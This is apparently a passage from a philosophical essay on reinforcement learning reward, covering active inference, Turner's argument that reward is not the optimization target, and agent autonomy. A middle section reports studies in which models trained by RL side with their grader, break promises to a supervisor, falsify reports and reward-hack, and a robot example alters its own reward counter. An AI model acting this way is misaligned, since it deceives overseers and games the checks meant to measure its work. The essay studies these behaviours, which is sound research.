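*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) applied the theory to a standard RL problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb another. The researchers first taught the agent to expect the right kind of motion. It then climbed the second slope without any reward.

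Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, set active inference agents beside two kinds of RL agent in a simple grid world. They treat reward as one more observation that an agent may or may not prefer. Their agents can also learn preferences in a world without reward, by coming to prefer what they have often observed. In a common form of the theory, the agent favours plans with a high value of

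$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde P(o)] + \mathbb{E}[\text{information gained about the world}]$$

where $\tilde P(o)$ is the probability that the agent's preferences give to observation $o$.

The first term can represent any reward function $r(o)$ if $\tilde P(o) = e^{r(o)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then $\ln \tilde P(o) = r(o) - \ln Z$, and since $\ln Z$ is the same for every observation, this term ranks plans of equal length exactly as expected reward does. If a reading of 10 gives the robot nine more units of reward than a reading of 1, then its probability under $\tilde P$ is $e^9$, or about 8,100, times as high. An active inference robot with these preferences would alter its counter, unless it could learn a great deal more by collecting cans. To make it collect cans, its designer would have to define its preferences over cans.

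Active inference's treatment of preference therefore differs from RL's mainly in notation. An active inference agent resembles an agent that judges futures by its own function, and it has the same problem if that function takes only observations as input. The second term is a more substantial difference, because it makes the agent seek information without a separate bonus, and the theory fixes the value of information relative to preferred observations. An RL designer could add the same term to a reward function, but RL does not require it.

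Active inference removes the arrow that carries reward from environment to agent in the textbook diagram. Preferences are then formally inside the agent, but this doesn't settle where they come from. Friston and colleagues chose the motion that their car came to expect, much as an engineer chooses the reward of −3 for a rescue.

### Whether training on reward makes an agent seek it

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that people often confuse what reward does with what a trained agent wants. During training, reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to it, but that doesn't mean the agent comes to care about reward.

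In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the AI's tendency to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. Later, the AI learns that the button causes the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, since training has never strengthened any thought about doing so. It may even have a reason not to press it, because if it cares about putting trash away, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

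A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people don't make that their aim. If an agent gets reward whenever it puts trash away, selecting for agents that get reward equally selects for agents that put trash away.

The robot's counter shows where the argument is strong and where it needs an extra assumption. Suppose the robot learns by a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they bring more reward than usual. If $p$ is the probability that it alters the counter on a given step, the average change in its inclination to do so is proportional to

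$$p(1-p)(10 - 1)$$

If $p$ is 0, this is 0 too, however large the reading would be. But if the robot accidentally alters the counter once in 100 steps, and the step size is 1, then after only 14 such updates it will alter the counter more often than not. If the accident happens once in 1,000 steps, this takes about 115 updates. Turner accepts that an AI could fall into this habit early in training, and suggests keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do.

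The same calculation shows that an agent may alter its signal without aiming at it. The robot can end up altering its counter all day without ever representing or predicting reward. The same may be true of the rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation, since their behaviour doesn't show whether they sought the signal or had acquired a strong habit of pressing.

### Replies to Turner

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The objection is most convincing for agents that plan. A program that predicts the reward for each of its options and picks the largest is aiming at reward, regardless of what its training strengthened. Turner had limited his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model, and allowed that some planners would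 seek reward.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "target". The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to bring in more reward, so reward is the algorithm's target even if the policy aims at cans. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to reach from the measure of success that its learning uses. An agent that stops learning after training can still try to reach those states, but it no longer uses the measure of success to learn. People keep learning while they pursue their goals, so the two processes are easy to confuse in them.

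Turner had assumed that an agent early in RL training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. The most damaging reply is that a language model has already read a great deal about reward, graders and AI training before its RL training begins. In 2025 he conceded that he hadn't understood this, and that models aiming at reward were more likely than he had thought. He still predicted that ordinary RL training wouldn't produce such a model on its own. He also argued that most of what people call reward hacking is mislabelled, because a model that finds an unintended way to pass a test may be aiming to pass the test rather than to get the reward. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, researchers gradually trained a model towards interfering with its own reward, and it did so in well under 1% of trials.

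### When the location of reward affects behaviour

Suppose the engineer disconnects the robot's counter after training, so that the reward is always 0, and the robot knows this. If the robot aims at the reward signal, it no longer has any reason to prefer one action to another, unless it can reconnect the counter. It keeps collecting cans if it scores possible futures at 1 point per can collected, or if training shaped it to collect cans and it has stopped learning.

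The formal location of reward therefore matters directly to behaviour only for an agent that aims at the signal. Because the signal comes from its environment, this agent has a reason to find out what produces the signal and whether it can control the source. But it gains nothing by trying if the critic is beyond its control, as the textbook says it should be. For an agent that reward has only shaped, the source of the signal matters during learning, because the agent may learn to alter the critic if it can. For an agent that judges possible futures by its own function, the important question is what the function scores.

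### Whether trained language models follow the grader

Researchers can't simply watch a language model work to learn whether it is trying to do what its developers intended or trying to get a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both goals lead to the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Their procedure had three steps:

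1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. For example, the grader might like double quotation marks and users single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

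The swap is important. In early tests with only one authority, a model that learned what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them. With the two authorities in conflict, the model can't please both. If $R$ is the share of answers in style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{other authority prefers } f)$$

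where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln[R/(1-R)]$. A positive number means that the model sided with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then compared four stages of o3's training on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

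Quotation marks are harmless, so the team ran a similar test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when documents said the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
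| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model broke its promise at close to its usual rate when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but rarely when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had similar results.

Training that rewards cheating seems to have a stronger effect. Training on coding tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught two models to get passing scores without solving the problems. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

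The reasoning that models write before they answer offers evidence for the same conclusion. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post that OpenAI published, describes a rise in reasoning about grading and oversight during part of o3's RL training, both in games and in tests of capability and alignment. A sceptical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the post's caveats that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training and that thinking about graders isn't harmful in itself.

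Written reasoning may also leave things out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than the presence of a representation alone, because it shows that the model was using the representation.

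The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results may also not apply to the publicly released o3. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released model scored lower than the two training copies and suggested that safety training was the reason, though such training might hide the tendency without removing it.

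Turner's claim about training is harder to defend for these models than for the robot that puts away trash. RL seems to have shaped a policy that at least sometimes aims at what the grader rewards. But the models received no reward during the tests, so they were acting on beliefs about a grader, not responding to a signal. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that wants approval for another reason, such as avoiding changes from more training.

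Turner's test for a reward optimiser is stricter. The model must reliably choose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward, meaning more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and it must try to influence the reward signal. Breaking a promise in order to finish a task doesn't qualify, because according to the documents the grader rewarded finishing. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case in which a user asked o3 for an odd number, and o3 gave an even one after seeing that a grader would reward it. That is closer to choosing reward without a finished task. In the tests they designed to reveal such behaviour, the early and late copies of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

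## Whether an outside reward makes an agent less autonomous

An agent can pursue a goal without aiming at its reward signal, but that goal may still not be the agent's own. Philosophers who ask whether something is autonomous usually mean whether its goals are its own, while engineers often use the word in a less demanding sense.

### Three senses of autonomy

In the modest sense, an agent is autonomous if it acts without supervision. The can-collecting robot is autonomous in this sense if it can work through the night with nobody watching. According to *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020), people in AI and robotics generally use "autonomous" this way and assume that the machine has a fixed goal.

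An agent can also be autonomous in that it learns how to achieve its ends. Russell and Norvig's textbook uses "autonomy" to mean an agent's independence from its designers' knowledge. A robot that learns that the kitchen has the most cans after lunch is more autonomous in this sense than one that follows a route an engineer programmed.

In its most demanding sense, autonomy means having ends of one's own. The word's Greek roots mean "self" and "law", and Kant took autonomy to be giving oneself the law. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ability to set one's own goals and values strong autonomy. Choosing the means to a goal that somebody else supplied is only weak autonomy. Strong autonomy also worries people in machines like those Wheeler describes in *Autonomy*, whose self-generated goals diverge from ours.

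Writers sometimes combine these senses. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines its highest level of autonomy as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. But these two properties can occur separately, since a teenager with strict parents can have her own goals and a clock can run unsupervised for years without having any.

The physical location of reward can affect whether an agent acts without supervision. A robot can't learn overnight if a person has to press a button for every reward, but it can if the engineer puts the critic on board. An agent needs a reward from somewhere to learn its own means, but a fixed critic leads to the same learning on either side of the formal boundary between agent and environment. Whether an agent has ends of its own does seem, at first sight, to depend on where its reward comes from.

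### From outside reward to heteronomy

The argument that it does goes like this:

1. An RL agent's reward function fixes its ends.
2. The reward function lies outside the agent.
3. A system is not autonomous if something outside it fixes its ends.
4. So an RL agent is not autonomous.

Ott (2019) comes close to this argument in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Ott contrasts animals, which generate rewards inside their bodies, with RL programs, which maximise predefined rewards, such as those for winning or losing at chess, and concludes that we must move away from externally specified goals if we want autonomous agents.

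A trained agent may pursue something other than its reward, so the claim that reward fixes an agent's ends is too strong. But this doesn't make the agent much more autonomous. If a robot trained on a counter's readings came to care about cans instead, the engineer's training still gave it that end.

The claim that the reward function lies outside the agent is more troublesome. It is true in the textbook's formal sense, since the RL agent has no action that rewrites the function. But the claim about autonomy is about who or what set the agent's ends. The argument fails because a reward function can be outside the agent in the formal sense without having come from outside.

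A reward computed outside the part of an agent that chooses actions doesn't necessarily make the agent less autonomous. A woman might decide to learn the cello and come to find a clean scale rewarding. The part of her that picks finger movements doesn't compute that reward and can't simply declare a scale clean, but she chose to learn the cello. Nor does counting the reward as internal necessarily make an agent more autonomous. An engineer can redraw the agent's formal boundary to include the robot's critic, but the engineer still chose the −3 for a rescue.

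The two claims also seem to be about different things. Something outside the RL agent may still be inside the animal, and people who ask whether a dog is autonomous mean the whole dog, not just the part of its brain that selects actions.

A careful defender would therefore stop relying on the formal boundary between agent and environment, and claim instead that something other than the agent determined its reward function. This makes the argument valid, and the claim is true of most RL systems. But it is also true of rats, since evolution determined most of what a rat finds rewarding. If an outside origin rules out autonomy, then no animal is autonomous.

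The defender can reply that evolution has no purpose for the rat to serve. The engineer built the robot to clear cans from an office, so the robot serves her purpose whenever it collects one, and she can change its rule when her purpose changes. Nobody has that relationship to a wild rat. On this view, an agent is heteronomous when it is subject to somebody else's ends, and an outside cause for its own ends isn't enough. The defender may add that a rat isn't autonomous in Kant's sense anyway because, unlike a person, it can't consider whether cheese is worth wanting.

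This reply has some force, but it has an odd implication for dogs. Breeders selected retrievers that enjoy fetching because hunters wanted birds brought back. If the breeder's purpose makes the enjoyment less the dog's own, a retriever playing fetch on a beach is less autonomous than a wolf chasing a deer. Some people will accept that, but others will think the retriever's enjoyment is as much its own as the wolf's.

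Having no master isn't enough for autonomy either. Suppose a memory fault scrambles the can-collecting robot's reward function after the engineer has left the company, and it now gets reward for circling a potted plant. The robot no longer serves anyone's purpose, but nobody would say the fault had given it ends of its own.

### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) gives outside reward a more positive role. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he defends calling RL systems "agents" and argues that such a system gets its goal from its history of learning from reward.

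He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that actions must come from learning. A bird has an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view. It pecks at some, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The pecking is then an action, because the bird learned the link between state and behaviour, and learned it partly because the state indicates pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates something and causes a response, but its makers built the link, so the response is not an action.

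Butlin objects that Dretske's theory would also count an image classifier as an agent, since it learns to answer "panda" when it is in a state that indicates pandas. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system must learn to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. The classifier can't learn this way because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The can-collecting robot learns to recharge, which brings no immediate reward, because a full battery leads to more cans.

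This kind of learning provides a standard for judging what the whole system does. A heart can work well or badly because natural selection gave it a function, though it doesn't pursue anything. Similarly, the robot's trips to its base can go well or badly, depending on how much they contribute to its reward. Butlin calls such a standard a goal of the system, but he doesn't mean that the robot has the goal in mind, as a person might.

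The account depends on a system's history, as four robots with the same behaviour can show:

- One learned by RL when to search and when to recharge. It is an agent.
- Another learned the same way, and then the engineer switched its learning off. It is still an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does.
- A third learned by supervised learning to copy the first robot's choices. It is not an agent, because its training only matched outputs to inputs and ignored what the outputs led to.
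- The last received the complete table of its environment from the engineer and calculated the best policy. It isn't an agent either, since it learned nothing. Butlin remarks that planners of this kind "have little autonomy".

The first and last robots can have the same reward function in the same place. So if the first is more autonomous, as Butlin implies, the location of reward can't be the reason. He uses "autonomous" here as Russell and Norvig do, to mean independent of the designers' knowledge.

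Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that RL systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

Butlin doesn't think an outside origin prevents a system from having a goal. He points out that every real capacity to learn comes from natural selection or from design, so a theory that disqualified systems with such origins would imply that there are no agents. But having a goal doesn't establish autonomy in the demanding sense. A saleswoman who works towards a target that her manager set is an agent who acts for reasons and has a goal, but we can still ask whether the target is an end of her own.

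### Ends that an agent cannot revise

A defender of the argument could instead drop the claim that autonomy depends on where an agent's ends come from. Perhaps everyone's first ends come from outside, and autonomy depends on being able to change them. In an earlier workshop paper, Totschnig argues that an agent is not autonomous in the philosophical sense if its goal is both predetermined and immutable. He argues that a machine could in principle avoid having such a goal, though he doesn't claim that anyone can build such a machine today.

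Totschnig is arguing against a common view that a rational machine would never change its final goal. The robot that avoided its engineer illustrates the reasoning, since its present rule gives very little value to a future in which it collects bottles. According to a commentary on *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig's answer is that an intelligent system would have a complex and nuanced understanding of its goals, and that its values would control any change to them. This fairly describes how people change their goals, but it raises the same question about the values, because an agent with immutable values would seem to be no more autonomous than one with an immutable goal.

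Yamada applies the requirement to RL. His scheme for an autonomous machine has three layers: basic functions such as perception and memory, a function that evaluates situations and selects actions, and a function that can rebuild the other two, including the machine's goals. He thinks RL provides much of the first two layers but cannot define and rebuild its own objectives, because designers typically write the reward function in advance.

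Yamada's claim is right about ordinary practice but too sweeping about what RL can do. Sorg's planning bird adjusted its own reward function while it foraged, and Zheng and colleagues trained networks that changed what they rewarded during an agent's lifetime. In each case, however, the designer's objective guided the adjustments, and the agent couldn't change that standard. Yamada's claim therefore still holds if it is about an agent's highest standard.

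Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, develops that version of the claim in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk given at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* (2026). His subject is moral responsibility, meaning whether it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish an agent, but the reasoning also applies to autonomy.

Suppose an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent might go for grapes by accident, or because it wrongly believes that the path leads to cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will go for cheese. Similarly, an agent with a bad reward function can't choose good actions knowingly and competently. It can't learn to do so either, because it uses that same reward function to measure success as it learns. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't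 truly responsible for the bad things it does.

He considers several ways out:

- **A bigger world.** Giving the agent more options doesn't change what it is looking for.
- **Randomness.** An agent that sometimes picks the other option is less predictable, but no freer.
- **A learned reward function.** Something has to judge which reward functions are better, and that higher standard is itself fixed in advance.
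- **A reward for doing whatever morality requires.** Such an agent could reason its way to new principles. But another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and no moral principle would then have any grip on it.
- **Convergence, as with beliefs.** People who start with different beliefs tend to agree once they have enough evidence, so perhaps agents that start with different rewards would end up with the same aims. Sripada replies that a reward function doesn't correspond to a belief. It corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and learning doesn't change that rule.

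If people are RL agents, the conclusion applies to them too. Sripada regards whether they are as an open empirical question.

The reply about learned reward functions is the strongest of these, but it may set a requirement that no agent can meet. Any agent that revises an end for a reason relies on some other standard while doing so, so nothing could be autonomous if autonomy required an agent to choose all its standards. Anyone who believes that people are sometimes autonomous therefore needs a weaker requirement, perhaps that an agent can revise any particular end in light of its others, even though it can never question all of them at once. Sripada describes RL as a "foundationalist" picture, with one standard at the bottom that nothing else can correct. If human values instead correct each other, people could meet the weaker requirement, while an agent with a single fixed reward function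 could not.

Sripada's first step also assumes an agent that chooses by accurate estimates of reward. It applies less well to an agent that reward has only shaped. For example, a robot that learned to collect cans in training and no longer learns may keep collecting them, knowingly and competently in the ordinary sense of those words, even though a different action would now bring more reward.

### Internal reward that serves a designer

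Internal reward might make an agent autonomous even if outside reward doesn't by itself make it heteronomous. Ott suggests this when he describes programs that set their own goals as a shift towards internally specified rewards. He wants agents to be able to assess a stimulus and assign it their own reward, as football fans do when they feel euphoric because a ball has crossed a line.

The bounded agents of Sorg and colleagues are a clear counterexample. The bird that couldn't see worms learned from a reward that differed from the designer's objective, but the designer chose that reward to make the bird eat more worms, which was the objective.

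An agent can have different goals from its designer and still serve the designer completely. If a manager rewards her staff for tidy desks because tidiness prevents accidents, she gives them an aim that isn't hers without giving them any independence.

Ott wants more than an internal reward, though. The interesting cases are agents that, like his football fans, acquire ends nobody specified. The fans weren't born with a reward for goals, and no designer gave them one.

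### A robot that learned to reach

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, tried to produce such an agent. They define a goal as a set of interchangeable states that an agent wants to bring about through its own actions. Having a sandwich is a goal, and states that differ only in room temperature are interchangeable for it. Sunny weather isn't a goal, because the agent can't bring it about. Getting more reward isn't a goal either, because the agent never reaches a point where it has finished.

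They propose that a goal is a summary of a reward function. It describes what an agent desires, but the reward determines the desire. In their method, the program observes a context $c$, such as what the camera sees, chooses an action $a$, and receives a reward. It then tries to explain the reward as

$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a) \rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

Here $h(c)$ is the goal that the context suggests, and $f(a)$ is the outcome of the action. The reward is higher when the outcome is closer to the goal. The last two terms account for whatever depends only on the context or only on the action.

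A small example shows how a goal can emerge from a reward that doesn't mention one. Let $c$ be −1 if an object is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and let $a$ be −1 or 1 for the side to which a hand moves. Suppose the reward is $2ca$, which is 2 if the sides match and −2 if they don't. Then

$$2ca = -(c-a)^2 + c^2 + a^2$$

so the goal is the object's position and the outcome is the hand's. Rolf and Asada prove that such a rewriting exists for any reward function.

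They tested the method on a robot arm with a moving object in view. The only reward came from visual saliency, a measure of how much things in a scene stand out, and the robot had no instruction to touch anything. The context also contained the hand's previous position and irrelevant noise. In five trials of a million samples each, the program came to represent the object's position as its goal and the hand's position as the outcome of its action. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match, the error was about 0.05 for the object and 0.2 for the hand. By the end, the hand touched the object every time.

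Rolf and Asada ask, "Are these goals the robot's 'own' goals?" and leave the question open. Their definition suggests a mixed answer. Nobody specified reaching as a goal, and the robot worked out for itself what its reward amounted to. But if a goal only describes a desire that the reward determines, it is no more the robot's own than the reward is, and researchers chose to reward saliency. And if every reward function can be rewritten in terms of goals, as the proof shows, then even the chess program has goals of this kind, and they are too common to be a mark of autonomy.

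### Agents that set their own goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, review programs that choose what to attempt. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". A goal, in their usage, has two parts: a compact description, such as "the block is in the left corner", and a function that scores how well the agent has achieved it. The environment provides no reward. An autotelic agent repeats the following loop:

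1. It observes its situation and picks a goal.
2. It acts with that goal as an input to its policy.
3. It scores the attempt with the goal's own function, and uses the score as reward.
4. It updates its policy, and in advanced versions also its ways of describing, choosing and scoring goals.

The agent can also learn from failure. If it tried to push the block to the left corner and the block stopped in the middle, the agent can score the same movements as a successful attempt at the goal "the block is in the middle".

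In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Oudeyer (2022) recommends expressing goals in language because an agent can then combine familiar goals into new ones. With five verbs and eight objects, an agent could give itself up to 40 goals, including some that nobody had thought of.

How much an autotelic agent contributes to its own goals and scoring varies a lot. Colas and colleagues call any program that selects its own goals autotelic, even if engineers supplied the list of possible goals and all the scoring functions. Whether the label applies can also depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a new mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic reward at the start of each episode. Its makers treated the mechanism that picks the mixture as separate from the agent, but Colas and colleagues point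 out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism as part of the agent. Moving that boundary doesn't change what the program does, so it can't make the program more autonomous.

Letting an agent choose its own goals also brings back the problem of an agent that sets its own reward. A robot rewarded for achieving whatever goal it picks can pick "leave the blocks where they are" and succeed every time. Designers can prevent this by having the program choose goals by learning progress, which is how much the robot's success rate at a goal has improved. If its success rate at leaving the blocks alone stays at 100%, its progress is zero. If its success rate at stacking them has gone from 10% to 25%, its progress is 15 percentage points, so it practises stacking until it stops improving.

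The robot must not be free to choose *that* rule, or the same problem arises. So an agent can set its own goals only if it chooses them by some standard it can't change at will. This needn't count against its autonomy, since people have such standards too. Nobody can simply decide to find opera thrilling, and someone who could would have no reason to look for music she liked.

These systems still reflect the researchers' purposes. Colas and colleagues want agents that acquire many skills, and they suggest testing trained agents by having people give them goals. They also acknowledge that researchers judge which of the agent's behaviours are interesting.

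### Five cases compared

The table compares five agents by their ends. All five can act without supervision and learn their own means, assuming the chess program learned by playing.

| Agent | What fixed its ends | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Programmers, who chose to reward winning | How it plays, but not what it plays for |
| Curiosity-driven robot | Researchers chose a general rule, and experience determines what satisfies it | What interests it at the moment |
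| Goal-generating agent | Researchers chose a rule for picking goals, and the agent picks them | Its current goal, and in some versions how it describes and scores goals |
| Animal | Evolution, along with the animal's bodily state and what it has learned | What it seeks, but probably not by reflection |
| Person with a new pursuit | Inherited dispositions, other people and the person's own decisions | The pursuit itself, for reasons |

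If RL theory fits animals and people, reward lies outside the RL agent in every row, so any differences in autonomy between the five must come from something else. Physical location doesn't separate them well either, because an engineer could install the chess program's critic in the same machine as the program.

The curiosity-driven robot and the goal-generating agent differ importantly from the chess program because their designers didn't know which goals the agents would have a week later. Their independence from what the designers knew therefore covers particular goals as well as means, but a designer can want exactly that kind of unpredictability.

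People's new pursuits are harder to classify. Sripada illustrates a process he calls reward attachment with a boy who becomes a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The boy finds it innately rewarding to be with his father and friends and to watch athletic feats. After enough Sundays watching games on television, he finds the team itself rewarding. Evolution supplied the basis for this attachment but did not determine which team he would support, and a boy in another city would have become attached to a different one.

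An adult who takes up birdwatching because a friend invited her may acquire her pursuit in much the same way. But unlike the goal-generating agent, which drops a goal when its rule for picking goals favours another, she can give up birdwatching because it takes her away from her children at weekends. She might also keep it up for years without getting any better, because she has decided that being outdoors is good for her. Sripada would presumably say that these considerations move her only because they connect with something that was rewarding to her from the start. If so, she can revise her ends far more than any of the machines can, but not without limit. If reflection can also change what is fundamentally rewarding to her, then she isn't an RL agent of the kind he describes.

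## Whether reward tied to self-maintenance would make a machine autonomous

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. An animal gets its first ends from evolution and can revise few of them, but enactivists think these ends are still its own, because it would soon cease to exist if it stopped eating, breathing and avoiding injury. If they are right about animals, an engineer might hope to give a robot ends of its own by rewarding it for keeping itself going.

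### How things can go badly without a scoring rule

Enactivists start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a theory of life that Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana developed in the 1970s. The standard example is a living cell. Reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the reactions need. If either process stops for long, the other stops too, and the cell ceases to exist. Later enactivists have extended the theory, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) suggest that later enactivists may have departed from it.

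Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas to contrast organisms with machines. A target-seeking torpedo has sensors, motors and feedback between them, but it exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism has to keep working to exist. A tear in the membrane is therefore bad for a cell and sugar is good for it, even though nothing assigns a score to either.

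Self-production alone provides only a crude norm, which distinguishes events only by whether they destroy the cell. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) added a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and can act to reverse the drift. A bacterium that swims towards sugar when its supply runs low is adaptive, so things can go better or worse for it while it is alive.

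Froese and Ziemke turn both requirements into design principles for machines, which they consider necessary but don't claim are sufficient. They also deny that a separate value system can replace these principles. In one of their examples, a robot has two extra inputs that its designer labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they argue that the labels mean something only to an observer. In their view, a value system just makes the connection between sensors and motors more complicated.

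### What reward functions leave out

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) apply these ideas to reinforcement learning. They ask separately whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the system itself.

For supervised learning, Rafiee and Sutton answer no to both questions, because people supply the labels that determine what is correct. A control system, such as a thermostat, does register at every moment how far it is from its target, but somebody else chose the target. An RL agent can also judge a whole course of action by its results, but they say its criteria "remain externally defined through the reward function". They think curiosity and other intrinsic rewards make the standards less rigid but don't produce autonomy in the enactive sense.

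"Externally" must refer here to where the criteria come from, since a rat's reward is also formally outside its RL agent. According to Rafiee and Sutton, RL lacks a standard that arises from the agent's own organisation.

They are less convincing when they say that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals, because some models have learned from their own confidence, at least for a while.

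Rafiee and Sutton don't say what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. They list battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as possible answers.

### Reversing the battery reward

Battery state is the easiest of these to test. Suppose a robot's battery has levels from 0 to 10 and each training run starts at level 5. At every step the robot either sits on its charger, which raises the level by 1, or drives around, which lowers it by 1. The run ends at 0 or 10. The engineer makes the reward equal to the rise in the battery level $b$:

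$$r_t = b_{t+1} - b_t$$

This is a simple form of Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic rule, with a full battery as the set point. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan is to charge five times in a row, for a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 \approx 4.1$.

Now the engineer reverses the sign of the reward. The best plan becomes driving until the battery is flat, which also earns 4.1. The two tasks are mirror images, because swapping the two actions and replacing each level $b$ with $10 - b$ turns one into the other. A learning algorithm that starts with no preference for either action will therefore need the same number of runs, on average, to learn the best plan for either task, whether that plan keeps the robot going or strands it.

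The reversed robot's value estimates are accurate, its policy is the best available, and more training won't change what it does. If its need for power set a standard for its behaviour, it would be failing by its own standard, but only the engineer, who wanted a working robot, has any reason to call its behaviour a failure. So the standard came from the rule the engineer wrote, not from the robot's existence.

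The symmetry depends on someone recharging the robot between runs. A reversed reward also needn't lead to a flat battery. If the robot earned 1 for every step it spent on a low battery, it would do best to keep the battery just above empty, because it would earn nothing more once its battery was flat. Many reward functions similarly give an agent a reason to keep running. But survival is then only a means of getting reward, whereas enactivists think things matter to an organism because they affect its survival.

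Froese and Ziemke would accept the objection to the battery reward. They point out that a robot without power rests until someone recharges it, so a flat battery doesn't end its existence. They make a similar point about an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table, but crossing the middle would make no difference to the robot.

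### Animals that harm themselves for reward

A defender of the battery reward could reply that if a robot has no norms of its own because its reward can work against its survival, the same should be true of animals. A rat will press a lever for brain stimulation that meets no bodily need, and a hungry animal that drank saccharin instead of eating would starve.

The enactive theory even allows for such cases. Barandiaran and Moreno, who also trace norms to metabolism, argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. In animals with complex behaviour, the nervous system plays this role. A subsystem partly independent of metabolism can presumably also work against it.

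The reply shows that an animal's reward signal doesn't make things good or bad for it, but enactivists never said it did. They say the norm comes from the body's need to keep producing itself, so the starving animal is failing by a standard that its critic didn't set. The reversed robot, by contrast, sits intact in a corridor and will work as well as ever once somebody plugs it in.

The reply defends the battery reward against the charge that it is worse than an animal's reward, but it doesn't give the robot a norm of its own. It also suggests that tying reward to self-maintenance is the wrong way to give it one. If enactivists are right, whether a machine has norms depends on whether it has to produce itself, not on how well its critic is designed.

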